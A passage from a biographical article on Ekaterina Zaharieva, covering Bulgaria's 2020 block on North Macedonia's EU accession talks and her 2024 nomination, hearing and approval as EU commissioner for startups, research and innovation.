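| Replace inscriptions on monuments in line with the agreed history | Nothing on inscriptions |
| Declare that no group in Bulgaria has grounds for minority status | Article 11, which Bulgaria cited, does not mention minorities |
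| Rehabilitate people whom communist Yugoslavia persecuted as Bulgarians, and expose former secret-service collaborators | Nothing on either |

The next step was the negotiating framework, which sets the rules for a candidate's accession talks. On 17 November 2020 Zaharieva told the other ministers that Bulgaria could approve the framework for Albania but not for North Macedonia. According to BTA's *Foreign Minister*, she wanted to add the 1999 formula on language, a timetable for carrying out the treaty, and a clear commitment to drop any claim about a Macedonian minority in Bulgaria. ANSA (2020) quoted her as telling reporters that "nobody can force us, including Brussels," to approve the framework without conditions.

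Zaharieva argued that Bulgaria had published its conditions more than a year earlier and that Skopje had not listened. Bulgaria also had a practical reason to insist, because the commission on history had stalled and Sofia would have less leverage over it once negotiations began. Greece had shown that a member state could obtain a binding settlement by refusing to let its neighbour advance.

North Macedonia's government replied that the block went against the spirit of the friendship treaty, and President Stevo Pendarovski said the demands went beyond the treaty's scope. According to OSW's *Bulgaria blocks accession negotiations with North Macedonia* (2020), an analysis from a Polish state-funded institute, Skopje was willing to continue the commission's work and revise its textbooks, but objected to making either a condition of membership. Skopje argued that the treaty already dealt with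 minorities and had a procedure for disputes about history, and that accepting Sofia's terms would mean giving up the Macedonian language and identity.

Zaharieva could have approved the framework and pursued the dispute separately, as Skopje wanted, but that would have been hard at home. Every party in parliament except the Movement for Rights and Freedoms backed the government's stance, and her nationalist coalition partners had helped to shape it. OSW concluded that Borisov had escalated the dispute for domestic reasons, as protesters had been demanding his resignation since July and an election was due in the spring. However, Bulgaria's opposition to North Macedonia's claims was older than the protests, and its list of demands dated from the previous year, so the protests explain the timing of the escalation better than the policy itself.

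### Whether the block fitted the presidency's aims

When she announced the block, Zaharieva cited the 2018 presidency as proof that Bulgaria supported enlargement. She had some basis for saying the two positions were consistent, because the conclusions she had negotiated in June 2018 called good relations with neighbours essential and stressed the continued implementation of the treaty with Bulgaria. North Macedonia had since suspended the commission meant to carry out part of that treaty.

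But the same conclusions listed the results Macedonia had to show before talks could start, and none concerned history, language or minorities. They also stated that the agreements with Bulgaria and Greece should end "any claims based on misinterpretation of history". In 2020 Bulgaria made those claims a condition of the talks it had asked other countries to open. Zaharieva also dropped her warning against separating the two candidates and was now ready to let Albania go ahead alone.

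The block therefore undid much of what she had achieved as chair. OSW judged that Bulgaria had "wiped out" its earlier efforts to present itself as an advocate of the Western Balkans. Support in North Macedonia for EU membership had fallen by about eight percentage points in the preceding months. The dispute was unresolved when Zaharieva left office in May 2021. Bulgaria's parliament lifted the block in June 2022, under a different government and after a French compromise that moved several Bulgarian demands into the accession process. North Macedonia and Albania began formal talks the following month.

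### Russia

Bulgaria was cautious towards Russia in the first half of her term. In March 2018, while Bulgaria held the EU Council presidency, Britain accused Russia of poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury. Most EU countries expelled Russian diplomats in response. Bulgaria recalled its ambassador from Moscow for consultations but expelled nobody, and Borisov said he wanted more evidence first. This preserved diplomatic contact with Moscow but set Bulgaria apart from most of its allies.

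In October 2019 the foreign ministry began expelling Russian diplomats accused of spying in Bulgaria. It expelled one that month, two in January 2020, two in September, a military attaché in December, and two more in March 2021 after prosecutors said they had broken up a spy ring. A ninth followed in April 2021, when prosecutors were investigating possible Russian involvement in explosions at Bulgarian arms depots. Diplomatic immunity protected the suspects from trial, so expulsion was the strongest measure available. Russia rejected the accusations and expelled Bulgarian diplomats in return.

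The later expulsions were a response to suspected operations in Bulgaria, whereas the Skripal case had called for solidarity with an ally. In the same years, the government built a pipeline across Bulgaria to carry Russian gas to Serbia and Hungary, so the expulsions do not show that it had turned against Moscow in general.

### The National Assembly, 2021–2024

Zaharieva won a seat in parliament for GERB in her home district of Pazardzhik in March 2017 and gave it up to become foreign minister, according to the National Assembly of Bulgaria's *Ekaterina Spasova Gecheva-Zaharieva*. She held the seat for only 15 days, though some biographies date her membership of parliament from 2017 rather than 2021. She won a seat again in April 2021 and in each of the next five elections.

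| National Assembly | Election | Zaharieva's membership |
|---|---|---|
| 44th | March 2017 | 19 April – 4 May 2017, then minister |
| 45th | April 2021 | Elected while still minister; parliament dissolved within a month |
| 46th | July 2021 | Member |
| 47th | November 2021 | Member |
| 48th | October 2022 | Member |
| 49th | April 2023 | Member |
| 50th | June 2024 | Member until 19 September 2024 |

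Bulgaria held so many elections because no party could build a lasting majority after the protests of 2020. Most of the resulting parliaments lasted only months, which left little time for legislation. According to her CV for the European Parliament, Zaharieva was at different times chair and deputy chair of the foreign policy committee, and also sat on the committees for European, legal and constitutional affairs. BTA's *Ekaterina Zaharieva Takes Part in Joint Statement* reports that as committee chair in early 2022 she joined counterparts from other European parliaments in condemning Russia's "unjustified" military build-up around Ukraine.

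She was also deputy head of Bulgaria's delegation to the parliamentary assembly of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. From September 2021 she sat in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), a human rights body separate from the EU, first as a full representative and from March 2023 as a substitute. Her PACE record, *Ms Ekaterina Zaharieva*, shows that she kept to the themes of her time as minister. In September 2021 she told a speaker from North Macedonia that Bulgaria was still one of its "biggest advocates" in the EU, then raised the harassment of people there who identify as Bulgarian. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, she spoke about the refugees arriving in Bulgaria and praised the Ukrainian army's resistance.

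Zaharieva resigned her seat on 19 September 2024, after her nomination to the Commission. Parliament approved the end of her mandate by 184 votes to 5, with 3 abstentions.

### ANZAK Invest

Zaharieva's CV lists five two-month assignments as a project manager at ANZAK Invest between 2017 and 2023, in the periods between parliaments. Her *Declaration of Interests*, signed on 20 September 2024, describes the work as "support to ongoing projects". The company does consultancy, project management, property development and letting. Her husband, Angel Zahariev, manages it and owns 99% of it. Neither document gives the exact dates of the assignments, names the projects or states what she earned.

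## Nomination, hearing and appointment to the European Commission, 2024

Each EU country proposes one member of the European Commission. The Commission's president assigns the portfolios, and the European Parliament then questions the candidates and votes on the whole team. For Zaharieva, the process took three months, from the end of August to 1 December 2024.

### Two names from Sofia

Ursula von der Leyen, starting her second term as Commission president, asked governments to nominate a man and a woman for commissioner by 30 August. Only Bulgaria did so, according to *Ex-foreign minister Zaharieva and Popov to be Bulgaria’s two EU Commission picks* (Pacheco and Voikova, 2024). The country again had a caretaker government, this time under Dimitar Glavchev, and an election was due on 27 October.

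Glavchev spoke to the parties' nominees on 28 and 29 August (BTA's *PM Continues Meetings with EU Commissioner Nominees*, 2024). GERB had nominated Zaharieva. We Continue the Change – Democratic Bulgaria, a reformist coalition, had nominated Julian Popov, who was briefly environment minister in 2013 and later advised the European Climate Foundation. Vazrazhdane and the Socialists also had candidates. Popov's coalition wanted parliament to hear the nominees and choose one, because it thought a caretaker cabinet lacked the legitimacy to make that choice (BTA's *Continue the Change*).

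Glavchev sent both names to Brussels anyway, in a letter recorded in the Council of the European Union's *Letter from Bulgaria to President-elect of the European Commission* (2024). "Our decision was difficult," he said, as quoted in BTA's *Bulgarian Government Backs Zaharieva's Nomination for EU Commissioner*. Sending two names left the choice to von der Leyen and spared Glavchev from choosing between rival parties two months before an election.

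Von der Leyen interviewed both candidates and asked for Zaharieva. Glavchev formally nominated her on 9 September, according to the Bulgarian government's *To respond to a letter from the President of the European Commission* (2024). The Sofia Globe's *At VDL’s request, Bulgaria nominates Zaharieva to be European Commissioner* notes that the government gave no reason for von der Leyen's preference. Two likely reasons are that the other countries had offered 18 men and only seven women, and that GERB belongs to the same European party as von der Leyen.

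The next day BNR reported that Nikola Minchev, a Bulgarian MEP, had said the old citizenship-for-money allegation raised doubts about her candidacy because von der Leyen put so much emphasis on the rule of law. Minchev was from Popov's coalition, which had just lost the nomination.

### Who can stop a candidate

| Step | What it tests | Who can stop the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Whether the government and the Commission president want the person | Either of them |
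| Declaration of interests | Financial conflicts with the portfolio | Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee |
| Written questions | Experience, independence and plans | Nobody at this point, but the answers count in the evaluation |
| Hearing | Competence, European commitment, independence, knowledge of the portfolio, communication skills | The political groups on the committee responsible |
| Vote on the Commission | The whole team and its programme | A majority of Parliament, by rejecting everyone |
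| Formal appointment | The whole team | National leaders in the European Council, by qualified majority |

The committee that holds the hearing can send more written questions or call the candidate back. If the committee is still not satisfied, the country can withdraw its candidate and agree with the Commission president on a new one, who then goes through the same steps, according to the European Parliament's *Confirmation hearings for the European Commission*. Parliament's president and group leaders can also ask for more information before they declare the hearings closed.

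Under the EU treaties, Parliament can only accept or reject the Commission as a whole. But since 2004 it has used that power to force the replacement of several candidates and changes to some portfolios, according to the European Parliament's *Confirmation hearings of the Commissioners-designate* (2024). Thin expertise and vague answers were long the main complaints against candidates, according to the same briefing, so Zaharieva's background was a real risk for her.

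### The portfolio

On 17 September von der Leyen assigned Zaharieva the startups, research and innovation portfolio. She said Zaharieva would help the EU invest more and focus its spending on "strategic priorities and on groundbreaking innovation" (The Sofia Globe's *Von der Leyen nominates Bulgaria’s Zaharieva to be European Commissioner for startups*). No previous commissioner's portfolio had startups in its title. One commissioner had previously covered research, education, culture and youth, but education now went to Roxana Mînzatu of Romania, according to Times Higher Education's *European Commission adds stand-alone research and innovation brief*. Science|Business' *Ekaterina Zaharieva announced as new research commissioner* (2024) reported that the split worried some in the research world.

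The mission letter from the European Commission (2024) set out her tasks. She was to run Horizon Europe and make it easier for small companies to get money from it. She was also to expand two funding bodies: the European Research Council, which pays for basic research, and the European Innovation Council, which backs risky new technologies and the companies developing them. The letter asked for three new laws:

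- a European Research Area Act, to let researchers, knowledge and technology move freely between EU countries
- a European Innovation Act, to simplify the rules for young companies and help them find investors
- an Advanced Materials Act, to support new materials from the laboratory to the factory

It also asked for strategies on start-ups, life sciences, research infrastructure and the use of AI by scientists.

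Zaharieva was to work under the guidance of Stéphane Séjourné, the executive vice-president for industry, and of Henna Virkkunen on technological sovereignty. Other commissioners were to be responsible for some of the measures that start-ups wanted most, according to Science|Business' *For the first time, ‘start-ups’ is in the job title* (2024). For example, the justice commissioner was to lead on the "28th regime", an EU-wide legal status that would let a company work under one set of rules instead of 27 national ones.

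### The dispute over her qualifications

On 2 September, before the research nominee was announced, 19 Nobel laureates in science wrote to von der Leyen asking her to give research its own commissioner and, according to Chemistry World, to appoint an established research champion. Chemistry World later wrote that Zaharieva's nomination appeared to go against this advice, since she did not seem to have any experience in research and innovation.

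The laureates had asked more loosely for "a strong supporter of research" with the leadership quality to carry out an ambitious strategy, as quoted by Times Higher Education. A politician could meet that description, and von der Leyen had granted their other request, for a separate portfolio. The letter is therefore weak evidence that scientists opposed Zaharieva. The European Academy of Sciences (EURASC) welcomed the choice and expected her "extensive experience" to bring momentum.

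The objection was accurate, however. Zaharieva's declaration of interests lists no post at an educational institution in the previous ten years. When the European Parliament asked in writing which experience was most relevant to the portfolio, she cited her management of large administrations, her work on regional policy and the 2018 Council presidency, none of which was in research policy.

At the hearing, Filip Turek, an MEP from the right-wing Patriots for Europe group, called Zaharieva's nomination "deeply troubling" and said Europe needed someone who understood technology, "not someone learning it from PowerPoint slides". According to the European Parliament's transcript, *Hearing of Ekaterina Zaharieva* (2024), she replied that the job needed diplomatic skills, political experience and administrative capacity. "Yes, I'm not a scientist, but I have a rich political experience," she said,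 and listed her posts from ministry expert to deputy prime minister. She said she would rely on the Commission's research departments, outside organisations and MEPs for technical knowledge.

Zaharieva accepted Turek's facts but disputed how much they mattered. Her case was reasonable, because a research commissioner spends much of the time negotiating budgets and laws, while expert evaluators make the scientific judgements about individual projects. But she did not address his two questions about how she would keep political ideology out of funding decisions and protect jobs in traditional industry.

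### The check of her interests

Before a hearing, the Legal Affairs Committee has to confirm in writing that the candidate has no conflict of interest. On 3 October it passed only three of the 26 declarations, and Zaharieva's was not among them, according to Bortoletto (2024), in *Financial statements of 23 out of 26 commissioner candidates do not convince*. It asked all 23 other candidates for more information or documents, so its request to Zaharieva is little evidence of a problem particular to her. A week later the committee had found no conflict in her case (BNR's *The European Parliament will hear Bulgaria’s candidate for EU commissioner Ekaterina Zaharieva* (2024)), and it later cleared all 26, as European Interest's *Legal Affairs Committee gives the green light for the confirmation hearings* reported.

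The committee's chair, Ilhan Kyuchyuk, called the analysis impartial and in-depth, but the Left group called the process "a total farce" because the committee met behind closed doors, relied on what candidates chose to declare and examined only the sections of the declarations on candidates' and their families' financial interests. In 2019 the committee had examined the whole declaration. Transparency International EU's *How the European Parliament fails its scrutiny of proposed Commissioners* adds that MEPs often lack the time and expertise for the task.

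If The Left's account is right, the review covered Zaharieva's husband's stake in ANZAK Invest but not her own work for the company, which she had declared in a different section. The review was also not designed to examine an allegation about her conduct as a minister.

### The hearing and her pledges

Zaharieva appeared before the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy on 5 November, with members of the Committee on Culture and Education also present. The hearing lasted three hours. Most MEPs had one minute for a question and she had two for the answer, which favoured short commitments over detailed plans. These were her main promises with a date or a concrete content:

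| Promise | Content | Date she gave |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up forum | Regular informal meetings with founders and investors | January or February 2025 |
| Simpler Horizon Europe applications | A trial in which applicants first describe only the project and send the other documents if it is approved | 2025 |
| Life sciences strategy | Support for biotechnology and medical research | 2025 |
| 28th regime | A joint proposal with the justice commissioner | 2025 |
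| European Research Area Act | Minimum standards for research careers; protection of scientific freedom | 2026 at the latest |
| European Innovation Act | A legal definition of a start-up; easier testing of new products; more public purchasing of innovations | None |

Zaharieva's most prominent pledge was to raise research and development spending in the EU from about 2.3% of GDP to 3%, a target governments had agreed on 22 years earlier. She said that most of the gap with the United States came from companies, which spent 1.3% of GDP on research in Europe and 2.4% in America.

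A commissioner can do little about this directly. By Zaharieva's figures, about 90% of public research money in the EU comes from national and regional budgets. Ivars Ijabs, a Latvian liberal, asked how she would get governments to spend more. "Really by dialogue. I don't have other tools," she answered. She planned to visit every member state, talk to finance ministers as well as science ministers, and use the European Semester, the EU's yearly review of national economic policies. The target's history suggests that governments are hard to persuade.

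She also avoided committing to a figure for the EU's research budget. When Christian Ehler, a German member of her political group, mentioned a minimum of €200 billion for the programme that will follow Horizon Europe, she promised to fight for an increase. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgarian European Commissioner-designate Zaharieva’s European Parliament hearing passes smoothly* (2024) reported that she wanted a budget of €800 billion to €950 billion, but in the transcript she gives €800 billion to €900 billion as the estimated long-term impact of Horizon Europe. She warned that reserving money for research would not be enough to protect it, since governments had recently cut Horizon Europe by about €2.1 billion in a mid-term review.

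Zaharieva was most specific about paperwork. The European Innovation Council took 238 days to get from the application deadline to a signed contract, and a small company needed more than 35 working days to prepare a simple application. She thought the two-stage procedure would at least halve that preparation.

She refused a few of the MEPs' requests. She would not reserve 10% of public purchasing for start-ups, because EU law did not yet define a start-up. She also rejected excluding Israeli researchers from Horizon Europe, saying that this would discriminate by nationality and that no project with Israeli participants funded defence research. She left open whether the next programme should fund "dual-use" research, which has both civilian and military applications.

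### What she said about AI

The mission letter gave Zaharieva two tasks on AI: to prepare a strategy to increase its use by European scientists, and to help set up a European AI Research Council. She accepted both, and said in her written answers that the council would be a main part of carrying out the strategy and would pool resources and encourage public bodies and companies to work together.

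At the hearing, Zaharieva said that developing AI takes funding, computing power, data and skills, and that no member state has all four on its own. The proposed European AI Research Council would combine them. She said she would consult scientists on a roadmap and commission a study of the options before launching it. She did not say how much money it would have, who would run it or when it would start.

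Zaharieva did not address the risks of AI in her written answers or at the hearing, although two MEPs gave her the chance. Lina Gálvez, a Spanish Socialist, mentioned scientists' worries about AI in research, but her question was about gender equality, and Zaharieva answered only that. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, asked how Zaharieva would make AI sustainable when large language models used so much energy. Zaharieva replied with the four ingredients and did not mention energy.

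Virkkunen had the lead on AI policy, which may explain why Zaharieva said nothing about the safety of AI systems in general. It does not explain why she also said nothing about risks within science, such as unreliable results or misuse in sensitive research, which her own strategy would have to address. The mission letter had also made research security one of her tasks.

### Approval

No MEP asked about the citizenship allegation, although personal independence was one of the criteria and they could have done so. Among the several Bulgarians who spoke, Tsvetelina Penkova, who had been one of the Socialists' nominees for the post, asked about the definition of a start-up, and Hristo Petrov, from Minchev's liberal group, asked about digital tools for culture. Because nobody raised the allegation, Parliament's approval is not evidence for or against it.

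The committee met in private that afternoon and approved her the same day (Kroet, 2024, *EU's first start-up commissioner approved, promising to promote investment*). The coordinators who backed her represented at least two thirds of the committee members belonging to a political group, according to the evaluation letter (European Parliament, 2024). They noted her commitments on the 3% target, a larger and independent research programme, simpler rules and scientific freedom. The culture committee also found her qualified.

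The Left voted against her and attached its reasons. Her answers on dual-use research and Israel did not satisfy the group, and it doubted that small companies and countries with weaker research systems would get a fairer share of funding. It also objected to her commitments on climate research and her support for nuclear research. Some of these objections were policy disagreements, but the transcript gave some basis for the complaint about countries with weaker research systems. When João Oliveira of The Left made three proposals on the subject, she said she supported all of them and added, "I don't know what else to add." The group did not mention her lack of a research background.

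Parliament approved the whole Commission on 27 November by 370 votes to 282, with 36 abstentions (European Parliament's *Parliament approves the “von der Leyen II” Commission* (2024)). The Commission needed a majority of the votes cast (European Interest's *Parliament approves the “von der Leyen II” Commission* (2024)) and got just under 54% with abstentions included. The vote covered von der Leyen's full team and programme, so the narrow result does not measure support for Zaharieva. The last step was formal appointment by the European Council (EMN Belgium's *The European Parliament approves the college of Commissioners as a whole* (2024)). The new Commission took office on 1 December.

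### The mandate in December 2026

By December 2026, the dates Zaharieva had given for the start-up forum, the application trial, the life sciences strategy and the 28th regime had passed, and the date for the European Research Area Act was weeks away. Her Commission profile, which in November 2026 announced her keynote at the Slush start-up conference in Helsinki, still lists the three acts, the life sciences strategy and the AI Research Council among her responsibilities. The list closely follows her 2024 mission letter and does not show which proposals the Commission has made or which are late.
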